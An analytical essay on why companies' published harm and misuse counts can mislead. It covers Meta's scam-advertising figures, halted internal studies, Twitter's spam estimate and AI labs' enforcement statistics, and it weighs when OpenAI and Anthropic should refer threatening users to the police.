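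Suppose people use a chatbot to run 10,000 scams a year. The company detects 20% of them, or 2,000, and classifies half of those as fraud under its rules, so it reports 1,000 cases. The next year it cuts the team that looks for fraud, detection falls to 10%, and it reports 500 cases. Its published chart shows abuse falling by half, although just as many people lost money.

Reported cases can fall even when scams increase. If scams rose to 15,000 while detection fell to 10%, the company would report 750 cases, 25% fewer than in the first year. If scams stayed at their first-year level and the company doubled its detection rate to 40%, it would report 2,000 cases and have to explain why its service seemed twice as dangerous. The formula leaves out false alarms, which raise the count, but it shows why a reported total means little unless the company also estimates how many cases it missed.

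### How a count shrinks without a lie

The easiest way for a company to find less harm is not to look for it. A team with no Portuguese speakers will find little fraud in Portuguese, even if nobody decided to ignore Brazil. A company can also halt a study whose early results are bad, often for a respectable reason, since early studies usually do have flaws.

Harms can also drop out of the count after detection. A narrow definition of fraud might cover a fake bank but not a fake concert ticket. A high threshold of proof excludes probable but unconfirmed fraud. Lawyers may then change "our product exposed 4,000 teenagers to this" to "some users may encounter this", which is accurate but gives an executive almost no information.

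Finally, a company can publish what it did about a harm instead of how much of the harm remains. Readers can't judge a claim like "We removed two million scam posts" without knowing whether another 100,000 or 20 million stayed up.

### Why honest staff look less

Economists have a model of how this happens without instructions from management. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) studied employees who divide limited attention among several duties.

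Suppose an analyst works 40 hours a week, closing user reports and searching for fraud that nobody has reported. Her manager can count closed reports but can't easily judge the searching, because a week without discoveries may mean that she searched badly or that there was nothing to find. She earns a flat salary and finds both duties equally tiring, so she gives each 20 hours, as her manager asks.

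The manager then adds a fixed bonus to her salary for each report she closes. Each hour she moves from searching to closing earns her more without tiring her more. Under these assumptions, even a small bonus leads her to spend all 40 hours closing reports and none searching, so the manager gets excellent figures.

An employer that needs both duties done may therefore do best to pay no bonus. The model can explain why firms pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well. It also suggests dividing the work, with one person doing the easily measured duties and another, on a fixed salary, doing the rest. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) described his work as moving from narrow models of performance pay towards ones in which firms also rely heavily on nonfinancial tools.

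Real analysts care less about money than the one in the example, and many took the job out of concern for victims. Balmaceda (2011), in *Job Design and Incentives*, used a different model and found that firms have less reason to narrow the jobs of people motivated by moral standards. But misuse teams can also face a stronger pressure than the analyst's bonus. If an executive's pay depends on a low count of reported harm, the executive loses money when the team finds more of it. In the example of 10,000 scams, raising detection from 20% to 21% adds 50 cases to the count.

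### Meta's scam advertising

Reuters obtained internal Meta documents covering about four years and described them in late 2025, in articles reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. The documents show that Meta's staff did track scam advertising. In late 2024, the company projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. Staff also estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, which brought in about $7 billion a year.

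Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the company's 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said Meta later found the true number was lower because the estimate included many legitimate advertisements, but he declined to give the new figure.

Meta banned advertisers only when its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. It charged likely fraudsters below that threshold more to advertise, which Stone said made them less competitive and reduced scam reports. A high threshold for bans is defensible because, among 1,000 advertisers who are each 90% likely to be fraudulent, about 100 are honest businesses that a ban could ruin. But the other 900 or so are fraudsters, and a company that counts only the advertisers it bans would count none of them. The threshold for counting harm should therefore be separate from the threshold for punishment.

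Protecting honest businesses also doesn't explain why Meta was more lenient with large advertisers. According to the documents, Meta blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" stayed open after more than 500 strikes.

A February 2025 document barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue in the first half of that year, about $135 million out of $90 billion. Lost revenue counted toward the limit whether the blocked advertisements were scams or honest ones blocked by mistake. Another document put revenue from the scam advertisements with the highest legal risk at $3.5 billion every six months, so the limit was about 4% of the revenue from that category alone.

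Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's other plans give his account some support, since executives aimed to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, a much larger change than 0.15%. A 0.15% limit could still be compatible with that target, because when Meta removes a scam ad, another advertiser usually buys the space and Meta loses only the difference in price. Even so, the manager in charge told staff to be cautious and wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails," so an investigator who read this would know that mistakes that reduce revenue will cause trouble.

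The documents also show how much definitions can change the count. Police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff concluded that only 23% broke the company's rules. The other 77%, roughly 112 cases including fake concert tickets and false job offers, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". The police didn't choose their examples at random, so the true share for all scams, which is the last term in the formula, may be higher or lower than 23%.

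In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. Meta spokesman Andy Stone later told Reuters that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025. Reports may have fallen because there were fewer scams, or because people stopped reporting when they got no answer. The 134 million figure counts what Meta removed, so it doesn't show how many scam ads users still saw.

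Meta's staff learned that regulators in Japan were checking on the company by searching its public library of advertisements for certain words and celebrity names. The staff found the most popular searches, ran them repeatedly and deleted the scams that came up. They called this managing the "prevalence perception" of scams. Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 scam advertisements a week. Stone said there was nothing misleading about this, because Meta also removed the advertisements from its platforms. The removals benefited people who would otherwise have seen the scams, but officials could no longer learn much from their searches about advertisements that used other words.

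Meta's internal measurements were better than the regulators'. They showed that banned advertisements fell from 19% to 9% of its revenue from China in the second half of 2024, after the company set up a special team. The share rose back to about 16% by mid-2025, after Meta disbanded the team. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the team was always temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Meta had measured the problem accurately, but managers tolerated the higher share. In February 2025 they dropped the goal of bringing Chinese advertisers into line with the rest of the world.

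US courts have not yet tested these numbers at trial. In June 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action over investment scams because federal securities law barred the state-law claims, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*. In August a judge called Meta's arguments for ending another such case "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*. In a separate case, Facebook users have asked a federal appeals court to let their claims proceed, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Users To Court* (2026).

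### Halted studies and edited findings

In 2020 Meta's researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, which measured what happened when people stopped using Facebook. People who stopped for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves with others less. School districts suing Meta said in court filings that the company then called off further work instead of publishing the result, according to Carrier Management (2025). The districts also said in the filings that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls, according to Aaj TV's *Meta buried ‘causal’ evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*.

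Meta replied that the method was flawed. Stone said, in a statement quoted by Legal Reader, that Mercury was a pilot meant to overcome "expectation effects" and had failed to do so. People who give up Facebook know they have done so, and may report feeling better because they expect to. That is a good reason to distrust the study's result, but a weaker reason to stop investigating the question. An outsider could better judge Meta's explanation by checking whether the company also abandoned pilots that had similar flaws but results that made it look good.

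Cayce Savage, who led research on young users of Meta's virtual reality headsets, told the US Senate that company lawyers rejected topics as too "sensitive" or "risky", edited survey questions and removed information from reports (Savage, 2025, *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*). She said they stopped her from studying how many children under the minimum age used the headsets and what happened to them, so she turned to public app reviews for evidence. Meta also cancelled Project Horton, her proposed study of ways to establish users' ages, after formally approving it.

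Meta said that its lawyers only advise and never edit results, and that research leaders choose the studies. It said those leaders dropped Horton because the company was already building parental controls and asking users to confirm their birth dates. Meta also pointed to almost 180 approved studies on safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. Savage answered that approval doesn't mean a study took place, as with Horton, and that the total doesn't show what researchers studied or whether they could report what they found. Whether or not Meta is right about its lawyers, Savage is right about the statistic, which is another count of actions rather than harms.

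Judges have disagreed about similar evidence. In October 2025 a D.C. Superior Court judge examined four documents in which Meta researchers discussed legal advice. She wrote in her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* that lawyers had advised researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" research in order to reduce the company's liability. In two of the documents, researchers relayed advice to remove findings about teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators could use them. Another concerned a presentation for Meta's executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

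The judge ruled that Meta could not keep the documents confidential as legal advice, because there was probable cause to believe the advice had furthered a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. She stressed that she had not decided whether misconduct took place. Meta disagreed and said "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

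In January 2026 a federal judge in California declined to apply the same crime-fraud exception to certain Meta research documents (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). In June a federal magistrate judge protected messages in which company lawyers urged an employee to alter a set of slides, but also ordered Meta to hand over more versions of the slides, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). In July Washington's appeals court refused to overturn the first ruling, finding no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had supported Meta's side. So neither a company nor the public can be sure whether a court will keep the company's lawyers' edits secret.

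In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken consumer protection law, after the state argued that the company's public assurances about teenagers' safety conflicted with research it kept secret, according to MLex. The jury set a penalty of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*.

In August the judge in the same case found that Meta's regular reports on how often users see rule-breaking content were insufficient to tell the public about the risks to young users (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026). An expert witness had testified that the reports assess Meta's compliance with "its own ability to detect problems" instead of the problems' real extent. That criticism is somewhat harsh, because Meta bases such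 figures on samples of what users view, which can include posts its filters missed. But Meta still writes the rules that determine which of those posts count as violations.

### Twitter's spam figure

Good sampling doesn't help much if the company samples the wrong accounts. Twitter used to tell investors that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of its "monetizable daily active users", meaning people who logged in each day and could see advertisements. Peiter Zatko, its head of security until January 2022, criticized this figure in a complaint to US authorities that July. He alleged that executives could earn bonuses of up to $10 million for increasing the number of these users but had no comparable reward for reducing spam. He also said that when he asked the head of site integrity how many spam accounts the whole platform had, he was told the company didn't really know.

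Twitter called his claims a false narrative full of inaccuracies, and said it had fired him for poor performance and ineffective leadership. Parag Agrawal, the chief executive, had already said that each quarter the company randomly selected thousands of accounts from those in the user total, and that more than one person reviewed each account.

Both descriptions could be correct. Suppose a service has 200 million accounts in its official total and 100 million outside it. If spam makes up 4% of the first group and 30% of the second, the service has 38 million spam accounts, or about 13% of all its accounts. The company can truthfully report 4%. Advertisers may need only that figure, but a user cheated by a spam account cares little whether the account could see advertisements. Elon Musk cited Zatko's complaint when he tried to abandon his purchase of Twitter, but he completed the deal before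 the case came to trial, so the Delaware court never ruled on the count.

### What AI labs publish

AI labs mostly publish counts of their own actions. Anthropic's total of 11.4 million banned accounts, for example, would rise if more people misused Claude, if Anthropic got better at catching them, or if its software banned more innocent users. The total also counts a fraudster with 50 banned accounts 50 times.

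Reports of child sexual abuse material are also hard to compare. Anthropic filed 15,079 in the first half of 2026, while OpenAI filed 75,027 in the first half of 2025, covering 74,559 pieces of content. This does not necessarily mean that OpenAI's problem was five times as large, because the periods differ, the companies have different products and numbers of users, and OpenAI may file several reports about one user or image.

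Receiving a large number of reports may not help the police. An investigator in New Mexico testified that most of the reports his unit received from Meta were "junk tips". About 75% of them required a warrant before officers could open them, because nobody at Meta had looked at the contents. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court ordered Meta to have a person review every report of new abuse material involving users in the state.

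The court also ordered Meta to report the rate at which it detects new material, and to improve that rate by at least 5% over five years. Most published statistics omit this rate. But the order doesn't say how Meta should estimate the material it fails to detect, and Meta supplies the starting rate, so a low initial estimate of that rate would make the target easier to reach.

| Published figure | What it counts | Why it can rise without more harm | What is missing |
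|---|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | Enforcement | Better detection, more mistakes or repeat accounts | Misuse by accounts still open |
| Child safety reports | Reports filed | Duplicates or unreviewed reports | Material nobody detected |
| Threat reports | Cases chosen for publication | More investigators or a wish to publish more | How common such cases are |
| Government data requests | Demands from authorities | More police interest in chatbots | Misuse the police don't know about |

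Outside assessments of the labs often depend on the same material. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on their promises to the US government. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was 53%. The researchers gave a point when a company's public documents showed that it had kept part of a promise. One of the promises was to empower trust and safety teams. Under this method, a company could score well while misuse of its models grew, and a careful company would score badly if it published little. The researchers recommend that companies publish evidence that outsiders can verify.

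Labs can estimate how common a problem is when they choose to. In October 2025 OpenAI said that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. A similar figure for fraud would be more useful than the number of bans. It would also be harder to produce, because fraudsters, unlike most people in distress, try to hide what they are doing from the software.

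### A count that resists pressure

The company should define each harm by what happens to the victim, and do so before it starts counting. For example, defining fraud as "an attempt to get money by deception" covers the fake concert tickets that Meta's rules missed. The usage policy can change whenever enforcement requires it, but the definition used for counting should stay fixed for at least a year. Reviewers should count a case if it is more likely than not to be fraud, even if the company wants stronger proof before a ban. Vague definitions also weaken outside checks. A judge refused New Mexico's request for a monitor to supervise Meta partly because the state had been so unclear about what the monitor would measure and by what standard.

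Suppose a lab handles a million conversations in a month and its software flags 10,000 as possible fraud. Reviewers read 1,000 of the flagged conversations, chosen at random, and find 200 frauds, which suggests 2,000 among all those flagged. They also read 5,000 of the 990,000 unflagged conversations and find five frauds, which suggests another 990. The best estimate is therefore 2,990 frauds, about a third of which the software missed.

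The figure of 990 is rough because the sample contained only five cases. The real number could plausibly be anywhere from about 300 to 2,300, and the lab should publish that range. Reading all 6,000 conversations at two minutes each takes 200 hours, a little more than one full-time job.

Random review intrudes on privacy, and nearly all the unflagged conversations belong to people who have done nothing wrong. The lab can remove names, restrict who sees the sample, and have a model read the conversations first. People must then check some of the conversations the model marks as harmless, or the lab will miss the same harms the model misses. Very rare harms, such as attempts to make a biological weapon, will almost never appear in a random sample, so the lab has to search for them directly.

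Staff outside the misuse team can estimate how much fraud the lab misses by running 100 imitation scams through the product without warning. If the software flags 20 and reviewers class 10 of those as fraud, the lab is catching and counting about 10%. If it has reported 1,000 real cases, the estimated true number is 10,000. It may be higher, because criminals are probably more inventive than the testers. Horwitz ran a similar test from outside Meta by buying advertisements on its platforms that promised returns of 10% a week. The advertisements reached more than 20,000 people.

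The people who produce the estimate shouldn't work for anyone whose bonus depends on it. Internal audit is a reasonable place for them. They should receive a fixed salary, as Holmström and Milgrom's model suggests, and their budget shouldn't shrink after a bad quarter. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, supports this kind of separation. They should publish the estimate on dates set in advance, so nobody can hold back a bad figure until after a product launch.

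A log should record every change to a definition, filter, threshold or sample, with the date, the reason and who approved it. When a definition changes, reviewers should judge the previous sample again under the new one. Suppose the estimate falls from 30 frauds per 100,000 conversations last quarter to 24 this quarter, but last quarter's sample gives 25 under the new definition. Then the new definition accounts for five of the six, and the real improvement is one fraud per 100,000 conversations.

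The same log should record each study the company stops, who stopped it, and what the study had found by then. Lawyers should be able to remove personal information and attach written comments, but the original number and wording should stay on file. The log may help plaintiffs, but it also helps the company if it had good reasons for stopping a study. Meta's explanation of Project Mercury would be easier to believe if a note from 2020 described the study's flaw and the plan for a better study.

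Banks, police and victim surveys count harm from the victims' side, so a company's filters and definitions don't affect their figures. A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment scam losses in 2023. Such comparisons will be harder for AI labs, since victims rarely know that a chatbot was involved. A lab could still ask a bank for 200 recent scam messages and check how many match text its model produced, which would show which frauds its own software had missed.

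A company with 150 staff can do a smaller version by reading 500 random conversations a month, which takes about 17 hours. If the reviewers find no fraud, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 6,000 in every million conversations, so the company should report "below 0.6%" rather than "none".

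## Deciding when to report a user to the police

A lab can reverse a mistaken ban on appeal, but it can't undo a police referral, which may bring armed officers to someone's door, or make up for failing to report someone before an attack. OpenAI had to decide whether to report a user to the police in June 2025, eight months before a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia.

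### What happened at Tumbler Ridge

That June, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar. She had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to possible real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders decided not to, and OpenAI closed the account.

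Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it didn't catch her. In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company discovered the second account only after the shooter's name became public, and then gave it to the police.

According to the authorities, 18-year-old Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home on 10 February 2026. She then killed five students and a staff member at a school, wounded about two dozen other people and killed herself.

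Other people had seen warning signs too. The Journal reported that police had visited her home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns. She had also made a Roblox game that simulated a mass shooting and posted pictures of herself at a gun range. A referral from OpenAI might have given officers who already knew her a reason to check on the guns again. They might also have filed it without doing anything more, so nobody can say whether it would have prevented the attack.

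Canadian ministers met OpenAI two weeks after the shooting. In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary said the company had not seen "credible and imminent planning" in June. She said it had since changed its criteria, with help from mental health, behavioural and police experts, so that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred to the police. She said OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks of the thresholds in its detection software.

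The attack came eight months after the flag, so the reviewers may have been right that it wasn't imminent. The fault may lie in the test they had to apply. O'Leary dated the work on new criteria to "several months" before her letter, which probably means before the shooting. She didn't mention anyone rereading the accounts OpenAI had banned under the old criteria. If nobody did, the company missed a second chance to refer Van Rootselaar.

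Sam Altman apologised to Tumbler Ridge in April. *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, calling the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". The families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman that month for failing to notify the police and for aiding and abetting the shooting. On 2 September, people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed 30 more complaints in a federal court in San Francisco. *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026) reports that the province has also sued.

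### The dispute over who decided

Both sides agree that software flagged the account, people at OpenAI reviewed it, and the company banned the user without telling the police. They disagree about almost everything that happened between those steps, as O'Leary's letter and Bond show.

| Question | Plaintiffs' allegation | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| What did the review find? | Investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police | A breach of the usage policy, but no credible and imminent planning |
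| Who decided against a referral? | Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, or someone under him, with Altman's approval | Lehane had no part in the decision |
| What was the reason? | Fear of political and public relations damage | The case did not meet the referral criteria, and political factors played no part |
| Who manages the investigators? | Global affairs could overrule them | They report to Jason Kwon, as does the legal department |

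One complaint makes its claim about Lehane "on information and belief", which means the plaintiff believes the claim and hopes to prove it but doesn't know it at first hand. It also allows that someone else in Lehane's department may have made the decision, and Lehane is not a defendant.

Kwon firmly denied that Lehane made the decision, but his statement to Bond doesn't name who did. Emails and sworn testimony could settle the matter if the cases get that far.

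Another possible explanation doesn't involve global affairs. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them* summarises a Wall Street Journal report about a meeting where staff pushed for more referrals and the legal team argued for users' privacy. The summary doesn't link the meeting to Van Rootselaar. But if lawyers prevailed in her case too, Kwon's denial could be entirely true, and the investigators would still have lost the argument to colleagues whose job is to protect the company. So even if Lehane took no part, the decision could still have involved a conflict of interest.

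The shooting also doesn't prove that the staff who wanted a referral had better judgment in general. Outsiders don't know how many other users those staff wanted to refer, or how many of those users never hurt anyone.

### When a referral does more good than harm

A simple calculation shows what the reviewers should have been asking. Let p be the probability that a user will attack someone unless the police step in. If the user is dangerous, a referral averts harm H. If the user is harmless, the referral does harm C, which includes a frightened family, wasted police time and sometimes an arrest. The expected benefit of referring is p × H and the expected cost is (1 − p) × C, so a referral is worthwhile when

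p × H > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + H)

If a needless referral does 1 unit of harm and a justified one prevents 99, a reviewer should report a user when the chance that the user is dangerous exceeds 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. A reviewer who is 98% sure that a user is harmless should therefore still call the police. The threshold is this low because an attack is assumed to be far worse than an unnecessary visit.

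H is smaller than the full harm of an attack, because the police won't stop every attack they hear about. If an attack would cause 198 units of harm and a warning gives the police an even chance of stopping it, H is 99. Each extra referral can make the others less useful. If the police receive so many tips that they stop only a quarter of the attacks they're warned about, H falls to 49.5 and the threshold rises to about 2%.

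The formula has no separate term for imminence. Timing affects how quickly the police need to act, and a distant plan is less likely to go ahead, which lowers p. But officers also have more time to prevent an attack planned for next spring. A company that refers only imminent threats leaves out some cases where the police could help most. OpenAI still describes its test as "imminent and credible" risk, although O'Leary says the company would now refer a user whose attack was eight months away. Reviewers need to know which standard to follow.

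### How the company's own losses move the threshold

A company that thinks only of itself puts its own losses into the formula. Before any scandal, it may expect to bear only 9 of the 99, because few victims will learn that the attacker used its chatbot. Its threshold is then 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. After a scandal, it may expect lawsuits, hearings and lost customers worth 199 if it misses another attacker. Its threshold drops to 1 / (1 + 199), or 0.5%, which is half the level best for the public.

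Suppose reviewers give 1,000 users a 3% chance of carrying out an attack and another 5,000 a 0.7% chance. Before the scandal, the company refers none of them to the police. Referring the first 1,000 would have averted 30 attacks, a benefit of 2,970, and done 970 of harm to the users who were harmless. The public is therefore 2,000 worse off because the company didn't refer them.

After the scandal, the company refers all 6,000 users. The additional 5,000 referrals avert 35 attacks, a benefit of 3,465, but they do 4,965 in harm because nearly all of these users are harmless, so the public is worse off by 1,500. The same conflict of interest has now caused too many referrals, and the company can present every one of them as evidence of its concern for safety.

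The bias towards over-reporting may be even stronger, because a person whom the police question by mistake may never learn who reported him and probably won't sue. If the company counts only 0.1 of the harm to him and still fears a loss of 199, its threshold for reporting falls to about 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

These numbers are invented, and no reviewer can reliably tell a 0.5% risk from a 2% one. But reviewers can rank cases, write down rough estimates and compare them with what later happened. They can also notice when the threshold moves even though the evidence about dangerous users hasn't changed.

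### From 15–30 referrals a year to 200 in a quarter

OpenAI seems to have lowered its threshold considerably. It usually made 15 to 30 referrals a year, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Inshorts. On 30 October 2026, it announced more than 200 for July to September alone, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). At that pace it would make over 800 a year, about 27 times the top of the older range.

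But the two figures may not measure the same thing. The older one comes from a newspaper's account of an internal dispute, and the newer one from the company's announcement. Rijo points out that OpenAI didn't say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned a specific person, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. If OpenAI counts referrals as it counts child safety reports, one user can account for several referrals.

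More users and better software would also raise the number, even if the threshold stayed the same. OpenAI's child safety reports give a rough idea of how much. They rose about 70%, from 75,027 in the first half of 2025 to 126,597 in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. If growth and better detection had a similar effect on reports of violent threats, they would explain only a small part of a 27-fold increase. The looser criteria that O'Leary described probably explain more of it, assuming the older figure is right.

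Even with a correct comparison, OpenAI would need to know how many of the additional referrals concerned real threats to judge whether the increase was good. Suppose 25 referrals a year used to uncover five real threats, and 800 now uncover 20. The increase would be justified even though the overall success rate fell from 20% to 2.5%, because the 775 extra referrals found 15 extra threats, a rate of 1.9%, which is above the 1% threshold. If they had found only three, the company would be making too many referrals. OpenAI should try to include the success rate of the additional referrals in the safety reports it has promised every six months, starting in early 2027.

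OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to news reports of two cases. In one, the Brazilian authorities accused a 36-year-old farmer of discussing over two months how to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the farmer for 54 days, released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and barred him from approaching his son. He was therefore arrested around 20 June, so his case probably isn't one of the 200.

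The farmer's lawyer denies that the farmer is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the omission matters because a violent sentence can look very different when the reader knows what the chatbot had just asked or suggested, and because the replies are the part of the conversation most likely to embarrass the company. A lab that reports a threat should therefore send both sides of the relevant exchange, so that nobody can suspect it of protecting itself.

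### Anthropic's reports to the police

Three of Anthropic's referrals became public between September and December 2026. In two of them, the user had threatened Anthropic.

On a Friday afternoon in August, a user told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as his target. Anthropic reported him to the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned his account, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), which relies on reporting by the San Francisco Standard. The man told the newspaper he had been joking. By 4 September, police had not arrested or charged him.

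On 26 September a woman in Florida told Claude she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day she wrote that she had a new gun. Software flagged the messages, reviewers read them, and Anthropic told the police. Deputies arrested her at home, and by 30 September she faced a felony charge under a state law on written threats of mass shootings or terrorism (Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*). The sheriff said she described using AI like a "diary".

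On 24 November a man in South Korea threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters and to send explosives by courier. Anthropic gave his messages and user data to the FBI, which alerted the Korean police. Officers visited him on 2 December with a special unit standing by, according to Global Times' *韩国男子与Claude聊天扬言炸Anthropic公司，惊动FBI* (2026). They found no explosives. The man said he had been angry about Claude's answers, and the police judged that he posed no real danger.

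We can't tell from these cases whether Anthropic sets a lower threshold for reporting threats to its employees than threats to strangers. The police learned of the threat to the sheriff's office within about four days of the first message, roughly as fast as they learned of the threat to Amodei. Two of the three cases concerned the company, but journalists are more likely to hear about a threat to a famous chief executive than about one to somebody's former wife. If Anthropic made 60 referrals in a year, ten of them about itself, and the press learned of two of those ten and one of the other 50, outsiders would see the same two cases out of three. People who lose their temper with a chatbot may also be especially likely to threaten the company that made it.

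A company can test itself for this bias. Staff could take 100 real threats, remove the names, and make two versions of each, one aimed at the company's headquarters and one at an unrelated office. Different reviewers would decide whether to report each version to the police, without seeing the other. If they reported 30 of the threats against headquarters and 18 of those against the other office, the threshold for reporting would depend on who was in danger.

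A company that applies one reporting threshold to everyone may still look harder for threats to itself. Anthropic's security staff told The Wall Street Journal in July that they use a "person-of-interest process" to follow worrying behaviour over time. The Journal reported that they were already tracking several people whom the company later reported to the police. Boguslaw describes this in a strongly critical American Prospect article, which also cites an Anthropic job advertisement that lists activism alongside terrorism and crime among the subjects an analyst should track.

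Anthropic has good reason to be careful. Days after the August messages, security guards in its lobby stopped a man who said an executive would be killed, according to the reports Brinsa cites. A file of earlier incidents helps a reviewer estimate risk, but nobody keeps one for a schoolteacher whom a user threatens. The security team should also have to meet the ordinary referral threshold before it sees a user's private conversations. Otherwise, a critic's participation in a protest and complaints to Claude could end up in the same file.

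Anthropic also handled evidence differently from case to case. According to Boguslaw, it cited an internal policy when it refused to show the San Francisco police the actual messages. But it gave the Korean user's messages to the FBI. The company may have had a legal reason for the difference, or may have changed its policy in between. Officers who receive only a summary have to trust the company's judgment, which is hardest when the company is also the possible victim.

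Anthropic's privacy policy permits the company to share data when this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm "to any person or to property", but it doesn't specify where that threshold lies. Brinsa complains that users can't learn from public information who makes the decision, how fast, or on what evidence.

### The case for privacy

Soon after the shooting, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist argued against wider reporting in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*. He accepts that, with hindsight, a referral would have been better than a ban. But he warns that if the threshold is too low, users could face police investigations, or worse, over what they wrote in private. The same rule would presumably cover emails, text messages and documents stored online, which make up nearly everything people write. He thinks the public should judge OpenAI by how good its process is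 and whether it followed it.

His argument is stronger because attacks are rare. Suppose a million users write something violent in a year, and 100 of them would later attack someone. Software and reviewers catch 90 of the 100 and wrongly flag only 1% of the other users. Even with that accuracy, the list contains about 10,100 people, and fewer than one in 100 is an attacker. The others include novelists, teenagers showing off and people in despair. Sending officers to all of them would do serious harm even if every visit went well, and some wouldn't, because an armed visit to a person in a mental health crisis can end in a death.

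Wider reporting may also drive away the people it is meant to find. Suppose 60 future attackers reveal their plans to a chatbot and the company refers 20 of them to the police. The company then lowers its threshold to refer two-thirds of those who reveal a plan. If users hear about this and only 25 of the 60 still confide in the chatbot, the company refers about 17, fewer than before. It also loses the chance to talk the other 35 out of attacking or direct them to help. Nobody knows how large this effect is, but the Florida woman's remark about a diary suggests that some people write to chatbots without imagining a reader.

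Cross-border referrals create another danger. The process that passed a user's threat from OpenAI to Brazil could also pass a dissident's angry words to a government that jails dissidents.

These are strong reasons against a very low threshold and against requiring companies to search more conversations. They are weaker once a trained reviewer has read the messages and found them alarming, as some reviewers at OpenAI did, because the company has already intruded on the user's privacy. Telling the police is a further and more serious intrusion, but by then the reviewer has evidence about that particular user, so the argument about a million users is no longer decisive.

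A company can also cite privacy to avoid an awkward report, so an outsider should check whether it respects privacy when doing so is against its own interests. If staff read conversations freely to catch customers who copy the model, but cite privacy when a user threatens a stranger, they are probably protecting something other than privacy. Companies should also consider smaller steps than a police referral. OpenAI can alert parents who have linked their account to their child's when reviewers see signs of acute distress. In April it announced a similar option for adults, who would choose a trusted person in advance.

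### Proposals for a legal duty

After the shooting, Canadian politicians asked for rules. In February 2026 Eby called for a national threshold above which AI companies would have to alert the authorities. Sean Fraser, the justice minister, said the government would make changes itself if OpenAI didn't do so quickly. In Quiroz-Gutierrez's account, neither man specified how likely or how serious a threat would have to be. Geist proposed that the law first require companies to publish their standards for escalation and the number of reports they make to the police each year. If those standards proved too strict, the government could then write uniform ones.

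Tim Marple, the former OpenAI investigator, was still criticising the lack of a US requirement to report violent threats when Bond interviewed him in September 2026. Courts may impose one before legislators do. If the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs win on their claim that OpenAI should have notified the police, other companies will treat the judgment as a duty to report, whether or not it covers future cases. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in June, rests mainly on a different argument, that the company failed to warn users about ChatGPT's dangers.

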